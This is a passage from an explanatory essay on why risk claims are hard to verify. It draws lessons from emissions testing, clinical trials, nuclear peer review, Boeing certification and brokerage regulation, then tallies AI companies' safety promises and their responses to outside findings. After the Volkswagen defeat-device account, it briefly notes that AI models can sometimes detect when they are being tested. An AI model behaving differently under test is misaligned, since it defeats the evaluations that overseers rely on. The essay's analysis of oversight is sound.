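Backtesting works because even an accurate bank exceeds its limit a few times a year, which gives testers events to count. For a catastrophe that happens once in a thousand years, they would probably see none. Suppose a company claims that the yearly chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000, but the true chance is 1 in 1,000. The probability of ten years without a disaster is 99.9% if the company is right and 99.0% if it is wrong. An outsider who initially saw a 20% chance that the company was wrong should still see a 19.9% chance after those ten years. Someone would need about 3,000 years without a disaster to be 95% confident that the yearly chance is below 1 in 1,000.

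Punishment also fails. Colliard points out that two risk models may agree about ordinary losses and differ only about extreme ones. The regulator then learns that a bank's model was too optimistic only after an extreme loss, when the bank has failed and can't pay a fine. If the government won't rescue failed banks that had reported cautiously, Colliard sees two remaining options. Regulators can require so much capital that any bank could survive its losses and still be punished, or reward cautious reports in advance.

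AI companies can partly get around this by testing for failures that are more common than catastrophes, such as a model giving a tester dangerous instructions. Outsiders can repeat those tests and count the failures, but that doesn't let them check the company's judgement of how likely such a failure is to lead to mass deaths.

### Cars that passed in the laboratory

Before selling a new model in Europe, a carmaker had to have the model's emissions tested in a laboratory. The carmaker chose and paid the testing organisation, and could seek approval from any national authority in the European Union. *From Laboratory to Road* (2017), by the research group the International Council on Clean Transportation, compared official carbon dioxide figures with fuel records from about 1.1 million cars. In 2001, cars emitted about 9% more on the road than in the official test, and in 2016 they emitted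 about 42% more.

Over those years, the official average for new cars fell by about 30%, from 170 grams per kilometre to 118. Adding the gap back gives about 185 grams in 2001 and 168 in 2016, a fall of only 9%.

Much of this was legal. The rules let carmakers test carefully prepared cars with favourable tyres and fully charged batteries, and declare a figure up to 4% below the one they had measured. The test involved gentle driving with the air conditioning off, so some gap was inevitable, but drivers' habits can't have changed enough to make it more than four times as wide. Lower official figures became more valuable to carmakers in this period, as governments tied car taxes to them and the European Union introduced fines for makers whose cars emitted too much on average.

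Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars worldwide with software that could detect an emissions test from signs such as the position of the steering wheel, the speed and the air pressure. The software turned the pollution controls fully on during the test and weakened them on the road, which broke the law. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the American limit for nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. AI models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested.

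An honest inspector repeating the laboratory test would have got the same false result. Researchers at West Virginia University, working for the ICCT, found the discrepancy by driving three diesel cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. The two Volkswagens far exceeded the emissions limit, while a BMW mostly met it, so the limit was achievable. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for over a year. It admitted to the software in September 2015, after American regulators made clear that they would not approve its next diesel models without an explanation.

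Since September 2017, new types of car in the European Union have also had to pass a test on public roads. At first they could emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, and regulators later reduced this to about 1.4 times. Earlier diesels had often emitted several times the limit, but emissions measured at the roadside have been much lower for diesels approved under the new test. Better engine technology contributed, but carmakers had little reason to use it on the road until approval depended on a road test.

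The road test set no limit for carbon dioxide, and the gap between official and actual emissions has persisted. A more realistic laboratory test narrowed it, but the European Commission reported in 2024 that petrol and diesel cars registered in 2021 emitted about 20% more than their official figures. Plug-in hybrids emitted about 3.5 times their official figures, largely because the official calculation assumed that owners would charge them far more often than they do. The Commission could measure these gaps because new cars must now carry a meter that records the fuel they use.

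### Choosing the measure before seeing the result

A medical trial usually records many outcomes, such as deaths, heart attacks and blood pressure. If researchers can decide afterwards which is the main one, they can pick whichever came out well. If a treatment does nothing and the trial records 20 independent outcomes, the chance that at least one looks significant at the usual 5% level is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The chosen outcome may have been measured correctly, so measuring it again would not reveal the problem.

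Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. All the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had declared their main outcome on a public register before publication.

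In 12 of the 25 later trials, some other heart-related outcome improved significantly. If the researchers had been free to choose which outcome to report, nearly half of the trials might have reported a success, close to the rate before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations. The share of trials that used placebos hardly changed, at 60% before and 64% after, which counts against the idea that later trials compared new drugs with effective existing ones instead. Drug companies gave funding or free medicines to 23 of the 25 later trials, and their influence should have increased the number of positive results. Nearly all the trials tested treatments that researchers had already studied, so the slowdown in discovering new drugs is also an unlikely explanation.

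Two explanations are harder to dismiss. Ordinary care for heart patients had improved, which left new treatments less room to help. The heart institute had also become more involved in designing and running the trials, and may have chosen questions whose answers were more uncertain. Both changes happened at about the same time as registration, so the study can't separate their effects from those of registration.

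The dates also weaken the case that registration caused the fall from 57% to 8%. Eighteen of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 2000, the year the register opened, so many of them must have registered after they had started. Registering late could still have stopped researchers from switching outcomes after they saw the results, but it didn't bind them from the start. Kaplan and Irvin say that they can't show cause and effect. Registration probably explains some but not all of the fall.

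A declared outcome also has to stay fixed. In a significant proportion of trials on the American register, researchers changed the main outcome after the trial's listed start date, according to *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*. Outsiders could discover this because the register held both the declared outcomes and the dates. If an AI company publishes its thresholds in advance, outsiders have a similar chance to notice changes, provided the old versions stay public and the thresholds are precise enough for a change to be visible.

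## Case histories of nuclear, aviation and brokerage self-regulation

In *Changing Business as Usual*, the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling (2011) held up two other dangerous industries, nuclear power and aviation, as examples for offshore drillers. Nuclear plant operators inspect one another through an institute they founded, and Boeing engineers did part of the government's work of approving Boeing's own aircraft. Major aviation accidents had fallen from 14 or 15 a year in the 1950s to 4 or 5 by 1991, even though airlines were flying ten to twenty times as much. But in 2018 and 2019, two of Boeing's new 737 MAX airliners crashed and killed 346 people, and investigators partly blamed the approval arrangement that the commission had praised.

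Choosing an example after seeing how it turned out has the same weakness as choosing a clinical trial's main outcome after seeing the data. A case history can still show how a mechanism worked, such as who knew about a fault and who had the power to act on it, but not what would have happened without the mechanism. Every American nuclear operator joined the institute, so researchers can't compare members with non-members.

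### Nuclear operators who inspect one another

In March 1979, a reactor core partly melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. By December, the utilities that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), because they feared that another accident anywhere could end the whole industry. Walter McCarthy, who ran one of the utilities, told the others that each was "a hostage of every other licensee". Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* (1994) is the first in-depth account of the change. The utilities were also tied together financially, in what the commentator Devanney calls a suicide pact. If an accident costs more than a plant's private insurance covers, federal law makes the owners of other reactors contribute.

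INPO inspects each site about every two years. Around 2010, a team usually had about 20 people. A third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other utilities for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying the plant's data, two weeks on site, and another week or two writing up and reviewing their findings. INPO matched industry salaries, so it could hire people who knew as much as those they inspected.

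INPO grades each plant from 1, the best, to 5. At a private annual meeting, its president shows the chief executives every plant's grade, and anyone whose plant got a 4 has to explain it to the group. One chief executive called this "management by embarrassment" (Taylor and Wolak, 2012, *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk*). By 2011, about 80% to 90% of plants were getting a 1 or a 2, which could reflect either good plants or generous grading.

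INPO at first sent its evaluations to the whole industry, hoping to shame the worst performers. Rees read dozens of these early evaluations and found them so tactful that he thought the inspectors were holding back, because chief executives worried about the risks of putting blunt criticism in writing. INPO then began sending each evaluation only to the plant's owner. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, says discussions became more candid as a result.

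To get that candour, INPO keeps the grades from the public. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a campaign group, has accused INPO of inspecting some plants too gently and questioned whether an industry-funded body can be impartial. According to Tuck School of Business' *Self-Regulation vs. Risky Business*, Andrew King lists transparency among the conditions for self-regulation to work. INPO does not meet that condition, but it does tell the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), when it finds serious problems at a plant.

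The best-known test of INPO's power was at Peach Bottom, a plant run by Philadelphia Electric. From December 1984, inspectors reported pervasive safety problems, including staff asleep on the job. The company resisted change through repeat inspections, stern letters and a private meeting between its chief executive and INPO's president. In 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut down. A panel of industry figures convened by INPO then condemned the company's restart plan, and several top executives lost their jobs. Their successors carried out INPO's reforms.

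Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) credits INPO's success to chief executives and private peer review rather than federal authority. The Peach Bottom case suggests otherwise, since more than two years of private pressure failed before the regulator closed the plant. INPO found the problem early and helped force out the managers responsible, but it relied on the regulator's power to stop the reactors.

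Insurance provides another penalty. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which the utilities own jointly, covers damage to plants and lost output, and charges less for plants with better INPO grades. A utility that left INPO would have to show the insurer that it had equivalent oversight, and would risk losing its cover. None had left by 2011. During INPO's first five years, some members challenged its authority, which became stronger after a review by senior executives, according to a presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank.

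### How much of the safety gain belongs to INPO

*Learning by Accident?* (David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell, 1996) measured the risk that a running reactor would have to stop unexpectedly. Most of these stops begin with a scram, a rapid shutdown that strains equipment and can turn one fault into several. Across 47 plants, the risk was 20% lower from 1980 to 1985 than before the Three Mile Island accident, and 49% lower from 1986 to 1991.

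The timing suggests that the reforms mattered. Plants usually improve fastest in their first decade, but these improved fastest later, after the industry had time to retrain staff and redesign control rooms. The largest falls were at the plants with the worst records, which INPO and the NRC had the most reason to press. Some of the difference between plants could be chance, because plants tend to look better after a few unlucky years. But such chance can't explain the fall in the average, since the sample included every sizeable plant operating before 1976.

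The study can't separate INPO's contribution from the NRC's. After the accident, the NRC demanded better training and more detailed reports, increased its inspections, and in the late 1980s kept several plants closed for years. INPO was growing stronger over the same period. Both may have been necessary at a plant like Peach Bottom, where INPO's expertise was backed by the threat of NRC action.

Plant owners also had a financial reason to prevent unplanned outages. Each day of outage cost roughly $384,000 in replacement electricity, based on figures from David and colleagues. When liability cover for a reactor cost about $800,000 a year on average, the insurer could lower the premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%, so the difference in premium between the safest and least safe plants was about the cost of one day's outage. The threat of losing insurance altogether was probably a much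 stronger incentive than the discount.

Later improvements have other possible causes. Taylor and Wolak note that the number of companies operating nuclear plants fell from 45 in 1995 to about 25, which spread common procedures, and that new pricing rules rewarded owners for keeping reactors running. About half of the country's reactors also passed from price-regulated utilities to independent companies, and Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after these sales. INPO's supervision can't easily explain that difference, because it covered both the reactors that changed hands and those that didn't. But *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, a later re-analysis, corrected problems in this line of research and found much smaller effects, which disappeared when it left out 2008 and 2009. INPO probably deserves a substantial share of the credit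 for the improvement in the 1980s, but nobody has measured how large that share is.

Unplanned outages are also an imperfect guide to the risk of a disaster. Before the accident at Three Mile Island, the site's other reactor had the lowest outage risk of all 47 plants. It had the same valve flaw that played a major role in the accident, but the flaw hadn't caused frequent outages.

Decades of peer inspection did not prevent a near miss in 2002 at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where leaks had badly corroded the lid of the reactor vessel, a vital barrier against the release of radiation. The US Government Accountability Office's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004) described this as the most serious safety issue at an American commercial plant since Three Mile Island. The NRC had allowed the plant to delay the shutdown needed for an inspection. The owner, the regulator and the wider industry had all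 failed to follow up on relevant experience at other plants, although sharing such experience is one of INPO's main jobs.

### Boeing employees doing the regulator's work

Before airlines can fly a new type of aircraft, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must certify that it is safe. The FAA delegates some of this work to manufacturers under a programme mandated by Congress, according to Good Morning America's coverage of the crashes. At Boeing, authorized representatives did this work as paid employees of the company, checking its designs on the FAA's behalf.

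The 737 MAX had new software called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that it was too high. In both crashes, a false reading from a single sensor made MCAS push the nose down repeatedly until the pilots lost control. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual.

The House Transportation Committee (2020) found that Boeing had concealed crucial information from the FAA, its customers and pilots. In one simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and judged the result catastrophic. Government guidance was based on pilots responding within about four seconds. Some authorized representatives knew about the session, but Boeing did not report it to the FAA.

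The committee also found that authorized representatives had an inherent conflict of interest. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. The FAA did not always correct the problem, as its managers overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's request, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX crashes* (2020).

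The House Transportation Committee's *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) acknowledges that Democratic staff wrote the final House report. The Senate Commerce Committee, then under a Republican chairman, also criticised both Boeing and the FAA, which makes it less likely that the House criticism reflects a political slant. The Senate committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the FAA was deciding whether to let the MAX fly again.

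The Transportation Department's inspector general concluded that Boeing and the FAA had nevertheless followed the established certification process, according to AVweb's *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*. House investigators also said that the aircraft met existing standards but was still unsafe, according to CBS News' *House panel blasts Boeing and FAA over fatal 737 Max crashes*. An outside auditor who checked only whether everyone had followed the procedure would have passed the 737 MAX, just as Responsible Care's auditors could pass a dirty plant.

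It is less clear that delegation caused the crashes. The inspector general found that the FAA had an incomplete understanding of Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, and government engineers with the same incomplete information might also have approved the design. Delegation still mattered because the people best placed to give the FAA the missing information worked for Boeing, which had a reason not to provide it.

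In December 2020, Congress required manufacturers to disclose systems like MCAS, gave the FAA a say in who could act as an authorized representative, and banned interference with the representatives' work. That ban is hard to enforce because the manufacturers still control the representatives' pay and promotion. Whistleblowers later told the Senate Commerce Committee that the FAA's oversight offices were understaffed and that the risk of undue pressure continued. The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General (2024) reported that the FAA still had difficulty dealing with allegations of undue pressure in Boeing's manufacturing, and made 16 recommendations for improving the agency's oversight of production.

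### Near misses that pilots can safely report

Aviation has done better at getting individuals to admit their own mistakes. In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. A crew from another airline had narrowly avoided the same mountain six weeks earlier after a similar misunderstanding, but the warning never reached the pilots who crashed.

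The FAA then asked pilots to report near misses, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976, NASA, which has no power over pilots, began collecting the reports instead. It removes names before sharing what it learns. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and the FAA can still investigate using evidence it finds elsewhere.

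NASA has since received more than two million reports. That volume suggests that people report errors they would otherwise hide when they are protected from punishment, although there is no comparison group to prove it. INPO's inspectors also became franker once fewer people could read their evaluations. But the NASA reports can't show how common any mistake is, because filing one is partly a way to avoid punishment. A pilot has more reason to report an error if they think an air traffic controller noticed it.

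### Brokers who have no choice about joining

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body that regulates American stockbrokers. It took its present form in 2007, when the brokers' existing self-regulator merged with the enforcement arm of the New York Stock Exchange. Like a trade association, it is funded by its members' fees, but firms that sell securities to the public generally have to join. FINRA can fine or expel a firm and bar an individual from working for any member. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency, approves FINRA's rules, inspects it and hears appeals against its decisions.

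FINRA therefore has the sanctions and inspections that Responsible Care lacked. It also publishes brokers' disciplinary histories. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2019) used these records to follow everyone registered as a financial adviser in the United States from 2005 to 2015. About 7% had a record of misconduct, and at some of the largest firms the share was above 15%. Advisers with a record were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct.

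About half of the advisers lost their jobs after misconduct, but 44% of those found another job in the industry within a year, often at firms that already employed more people with misconduct records. Dismissing an adviser therefore protected the firm's own customers better than it protected the public. As a rough calculation, if 7% of advisers offend at five times the average rate, they account for about 35% of new misconduct. Barring everyone after a first offence might prevent up to that much, but it would also end the careers of many who would never have offended again.

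These figures don't show that FINRA has failed. The records include customer complaints that firms settled, some of which may have been unfounded, and a tougher regulator can uncover more misconduct even when brokers commit no more of it. Nobody can observe how American brokers would have behaved under a government regulator alone. The study does show that the power to expel offenders has limited effect if the regulator seldom uses it. Since 2022, FINRA has been able to make firms with unusually bad records set money aside or accept restrictions, so firms that hire repeat offenders bear some of the cost.

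### Where AI companies resemble these industries

The three arrangements differ in ways that affect how well each would transfer to AI.

| | Nuclear operators | Boeing | Brokers | Leading AI companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of firms | 26 in 2011 | One of two dominant makers of large airliners | More than 3,000 | A handful |
| Effect of one firm's failure on the others | Could close the whole industry | A rival may gain orders | Usually small | Uncertain |
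| Outside power | Regulator can close a plant | Regulator can ground an aircraft | Regulator can expel a firm | Mostly limited to enforcing companies' own published rules |
| What outsiders can observe | Outages, radiation doses and inspections | Crashes, and whatever the maker discloses | Complaints, settlements and trading records | Mostly tests that the company chose |

Of the three industries, nuclear power is most like AI in its number of companies and the kind of accident people fear. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island would damage every developer's reputation. Trout, who works for an AI insurance company, thinks the best remedy is a specialised insurer, ideally owned jointly by the major developers, but expects them to form one only if the law pushes them to. Such an insurer would copy the part of the nuclear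 system that makes leaving INPO so costly.

Nuclear utilities competed with one another less than AI companies do, which weakens the comparison. *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry* (Ellis, 2015) gives several reasons why other industries have struggled to copy INPO: utilities served separate regions, used nearly identical technology and had no trade secrets to protect from one another. AI companies compete for the same customers and guard their methods closely, so few would welcome a rival's engineers for a two-week inspection. INPO now has a mild version of this problem with companies developing new kinds of reactor. They worry about their intellectual property, and INPO is drawing up nondisclosure agreements with them, according to *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (Gallier, 2026).

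Shared fate may also be weaker in AI. Taylor and Wolak argue that nuclear operators had reason to restrain one another because the country could get its electricity elsewhere, whereas banks faced less danger of closure because the economy depended on them. The more businesses and governments rely on AI, the more its developers will resemble banks in this respect. Nuclear operators also earned more when their plants ran without interruption, so many safety improvements paid for themselves. An AI company that holds back a model loses revenue, at least in the short run.

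Boeing is the closer comparison for how AI companies assess their own models. In both cases the firm's employees understand the product better than outsiders do, and they judge it while the firm is racing a competitor. The FAA at least had to approve the aircraft before anyone could sell it, whereas outsiders who assess AI models usually have less authority. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) says that developers can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of assessments that use confidential information. An assessor could therefore miss a result like Boeing's ten-second simulator test because nobody mentioned it.

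Confidential reporting might help with that, and it would transfer to AI more easily than peer inspection because companies wouldn't have to open their systems to rivals. AI staff could report near misses, such as a safeguard that failed in testing, to a body that neither employs them nor punishes their employer. But an AI engineer's report may expose a company secret, which is less of a problem in aviation because a pilot's report mostly exposes the pilot's own mistake. Removing names would also protect AI staff less well, because only a few teams could have seen the incident.

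One attraction of proposals for an AI regulator similar to FINRA is that membership would be compulsory, so companies could not refuse to join as they can with a voluntary scheme. FINRA's record is less useful for predicting how a regulator with only a few members would behave. FINRA can expel a small brokerage with little effect on its own budget or on the supply of brokers. If five companies funded an AI regulator equally, expelling one would cut the regulator's income by a fifth and might remove a service that millions of people use.

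## Counts of what AI companies promised and did

Nobody can sample the risk from an AI model the way the engineering colleges in Gujarat sampled chimneys, so researchers comparing AI companies mostly count items in public documents, such as promises in a safety framework or tests in a published report. Most companies score badly, but what the researchers counted determines whether a bad score means that a company's models are dangerous.

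### What the safety frameworks promise

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) calls one assessment of safety frameworks the most thorough so far. It covers twelve companies that published a framework after the Seoul summit. The researchers adapted its 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They scored each criterion from 0%, if the framework didn't mention it, to 100%, and gave firm promises more credit than statements about what a company "may" do. They weighted the criteria by importance and combined them into four equal parts, covering how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks and how it governs the whole process.

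Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%. The median was 18%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. The criteria describe what mature industries do, so a young industry was likely to score low. But a company that matched the best of the twelve companies on each criterion would score 54%, so most of them could promise much more than they do.

The median company scored highest on treating risks (21%) and lowest on identifying them (16%), but that difference is too small to mean much. The gap is wider for a hypothetical company that combined the best available answers, which would score 75% for governance but only 39% for analysing risk. A plausible reason is that an AI company can copy a bank's risk committee, whereas nobody has a settled method for measuring how dangerous a model is.

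One risk-analysis criterion is whether a company defines, at least in words, the most risk it will accept in each area. Meta got 75% for describing the catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI got 50%. It gave figures for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but nothing for losing control of an AI system. Google DeepMind got 10% because it referred to a heightened risk of severe harm without defining either term.

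The next criterion is whether a company sets a limit that combines severity with probability, and no company scored above 10% on it. OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't say what probability of such harm it would accept.

Meta earned its 75% for stating a limit, whether or not the limit is safe. The researchers acknowledge that a company could score well with thresholds set too high to catch a dangerous model. They also took each framework at face value, so a company that ignores its own policy loses no points. Companies outside the five leading developers gave the best answer on 16 of the 65 criteria, possibly because a promise is easy to make when a company's models are far below the threshold. The organisation behind the assessment also has a conflict of interest, since it helped write the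 framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third.

A score also goes out of date when a company rewrites its framework. Zhu traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. When the companies materially changed an existing commitment, they weakened it, removed it or moved it to another document 75% of the time. They also added 173 new commitments, and counting those as changes lowers that share to just under half.

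For eight of the revisions, the company published some account of its changes, but not a full mark-up. These accounts omitted 30% of the material changes. For another 34%, they mentioned the commitment or the general topic but not how it had changed. They omitted or only vaguely mentioned 70% of the changes that weakened commitments, compared with 52% of those that strengthened them.

These percentages depend on judgement. Zhu was the only human coder and used AI models for the first pass and for checking. The coders agreed well on which changes were material but less well on whether a company had announced them. The figures for missed changes leave out five revisions for which Anthropic published a marked-up text showing every edit, so they make Anthropic's record look worse than it is.

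### Promises to the White House

Sixteen companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) divided these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a point only where anyone could verify the evidence. For indicators about a particular model, the researchers looked at the company's flagship model as of 31 December 2024. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76% of the 480 scores. The whole team discussed and settled the rest.

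The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%), Microsoft (73%), and Amazon and Meta (67% each). IBM got 53%, Nvidia and Salesforce 50% each, Palantir 47%, Cohere 43% and Scale AI 40%. Adobe, Inflection and Stability AI each got 37%. Apple, the last to sign, got 13%.

| Commitment | Average score |
|---|---|
| Watermarking AI-made audio and images | 92% |
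| Public reporting | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% |
| Sharing information with governments and other companies | 53% |
| Red-teaming (attacking a model to find its faults) | 35% |
| Using AI on society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewarding outsiders who report faults | 34% |
| Securing model weights | 23% |

The top and bottom rows need correcting. Half of the companies made no audio or image models, and most of those got full marks for watermarking because they had nothing to watermark. The other eight averaged 84%. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and a thief who copied them could run the model without the company's safeguards. The average score for securing them is 23% in the table but 17% in the paper's summary, because the researchers counted full marks for Palantir in the first figure and none in the second. Without those marks, Palantir's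 total would fall to 37%.

All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but only five reported safety evaluations. Reports of what a model can do also serve as advertising. This pattern is consistent with one explanation for Responsible Care's mixed record, that firms follow the parts of a voluntary code that are already profitable.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, and the other ten companies averaged 41%. This difference can't show that membership made companies better, because the members include the largest AI developers, which have the staff to publish documentation and the most reason to expect scrutiny. Injury figures from voluntary safety schemes have the same problem. The study also doesn't record what companies did before they signed the pledge, so it can't show how much the pledge changed their behavior.

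Some points were easy to earn. The White House asked companies to work on "protecting children" without specifying what would count. Meta got the point for partnering with two child-protection organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents it from detecting some child abuse.

Even so, the researchers were stricter than the companies. Meta and Salesforce each interpreted a vague promise in a way that meant it had already been kept. Meta counted publishing details of its models as keeping its promise to share information, but the researchers wanted evidence that it shared information that wasn't already public. Salesforce took credit for a programme that rewards people for finding security flaws, but hadn't stated that the programme covered its AI systems.

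### Grades from a campaigning organisation

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) gives letter grades to nine companies twice a year. For the summer edition, the institute collected evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a questionnaire. Seven researchers and governance experts then graded each company in six areas, deciding for themselves how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged their grades. The table shows the overall grade and two of the six areas.

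| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Current harms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | B- |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C |
| Meta | D+ | C- | D- |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | C- |
| xAI | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F |

The lowest grades were for existential safety, meaning plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. No company got better than D+. The institute reported that companies had published fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear lines of authority. "Sometimes" understates the gaps found in the 65-criterion assessment, which looked mostly at earlier versions. Eight of the twelve companies it covered scored 10% or less for quantitative thresholds, and Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI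 each scored 10% for outside audits.

The institute campaigns for tighter control of AI, and some of its indicators reward agreement with it. One indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement the institute organised in October 2025 calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. Another is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire. The five companies that answered are the top five in the ranking. Cooperative companies may well be more careful, but answering also earns credit directly and gives the graders more to credit. Z.ai, which answered, scored 0.88 on a scale that runs to 4.3, and Alibaba Cloud, which didn't, scored 0.87.

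The independent panel reduces the risk that the grades follow the institute's own views, although the institute chose the panel and at least one member leads an advocacy group. Because the institute keeps individual grades confidential, outsiders can't tell whether the seven panelists broadly agreed or whether a C is the average of an A and an F. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud had not published safety frameworks, but each got a D- in that category, mostly in recognition of Chinese regulation. Changes in grades since the previous edition are also hard to interpret because the institute added indicators on safety incidents and military use.

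### When outsiders find a problem

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* mapped 519 evaluations that developers cited in 75 system cards, the reports they publish about new models, and found that 68% were internal. A few outside organisations help evaluate models from several developers, and some take money from the developers whose models they help evaluate. Outsiders also publish their own findings, which makes it possible to count how companies responded when someone else found a problem.

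In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (2026), Stephen Casper and three colleagues collected 449 reports that government institutes, universities and evaluation organisations published between March 2023 and August 2026. The reports contained 1,120 separate findings. The researchers kept the 211 that identified a model or developer and described a hazard that developers' own safety frameworks treat as credible. Of these, 179 met the researchers' preset criteria for significant risk.

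The researchers then looked for a response that was specific and proportionate to the finding, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company also had to document the response publicly and credit the finding. They found no such response for 154 of the 179 findings, or 86%. They could document some uptake in government policy for 40 of the 211 findings, and only one led to binding action.

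The 86% doesn't mean that companies ignored 154 problems. A company might have fixed a fault without mentioning who found it, replaced the model before the report came out, or kept quiet about a new safeguard because describing it would help people get around it. Outsiders often test the same popular models, so several findings may concern one weakness that a company fixed once. Some findings may also be wrong, or the company may have had good reasons to disagree with them.

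Suppose companies fixed 90 of the 179 problems. They documented 25 fixes in the way the researchers required, so 65 of the other 154 problems would have been fixed without such documentation. The chance that a company had fixed a given problem would then be about 50% before anyone looked for a documented fix and 42% after finding none. On those assumptions, silence is only slight evidence of inaction. It would be much stronger evidence if companies usually publicised their fixes, but nobody outside the companies knows how often they do.

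A documented response has limits too, because a company can announce a safeguard that doesn't work. Casper and colleagues recommend formal procedures that require companies to respond and someone to verify the fix. They compare AI evaluators with oversight bodies for food, drugs, energy, transport and finance.

### Wording, disclosure and conduct

The 65-criterion framework assessment and the White House study rank the eight companies they share in nearly the same order (the rank correlation is 0.86, where 1 means identical order). Both give credit for what companies have published, and a large company with a policy team can publish more, so the two rankings are not independent evidence that the leaders are safer. The Future of Life Institute's results agree with both studies partly because it grades safety frameworks under the same four headings as the framework assessment.

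Its grades for current harms are a better test, since four of the nine indicators are benchmarks of model behaviour. Meta does better than Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud on safety frameworks but worse on current harms. The other indicators include privacy and military use, so the reversal isn't purely about model behaviour, but it is still a reason not to judge a model's safety by its developer's documents.

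A company can also raise its score on wording without changing anything else. It could copy its competitors' best clauses into its framework in an afternoon and score three times the median. More precise promises would have some value, but they would not make the next model less dangerous unless the company kept them.

Counts of disclosure have a similar weakness, because a company can publish a test result without showing what follows from it. OpenAI reported four biology tests for its o3 model and stated that its models were close to meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* objects that the company didn't explain how the scores led to that conclusion, or what results would have changed it. OpenAI's report would still get full credit on a yes-or-no indicator of whether a company reports safety evaluations.

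The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that only 31 had a published safety result for that specific model, and only nine had one by launch. The 3.6% figure depends on which models are counted. The companies averaged about 95 releases each, so the total probably includes many minor variants that would add little risk. The share among each company's most capable models would be more informative, and it could be higher or lower. The companies may also have run tests that they didn't publish.

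A company's silence about a commitment is stronger evidence of inaction when the company would lose little by disclosing what it did. A reward for reporting faults only works if people know about it, so a company that doesn't advertise one probably doesn't have one. Half of the 16 White House signatories scored zero on that commitment, and there is little reason to assume they had rewards they didn't publicize. Security is different, because a detailed account of how a company guards its model weights could help a thief. Brundage and colleagues argue more broadly that companies have legitimate reasons to keep many details of their safety and security work confidential. For those details, counting public documents can't show whether a company did what it promised, so someone with access to the company has to check.

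## What AI companies did when their own thresholds were reached

Counting promises can't show whether a company will keep one when doing so would delay a model or raise its cost. Since May 2025, AI developers have faced that choice because of their own metrics on several publicly known occasions. Sometimes the company held the model back or added safeguards. At other times it interpreted the rule so that the release could go ahead unchanged, or changed the rule.

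### The release that OpenAI cancelled

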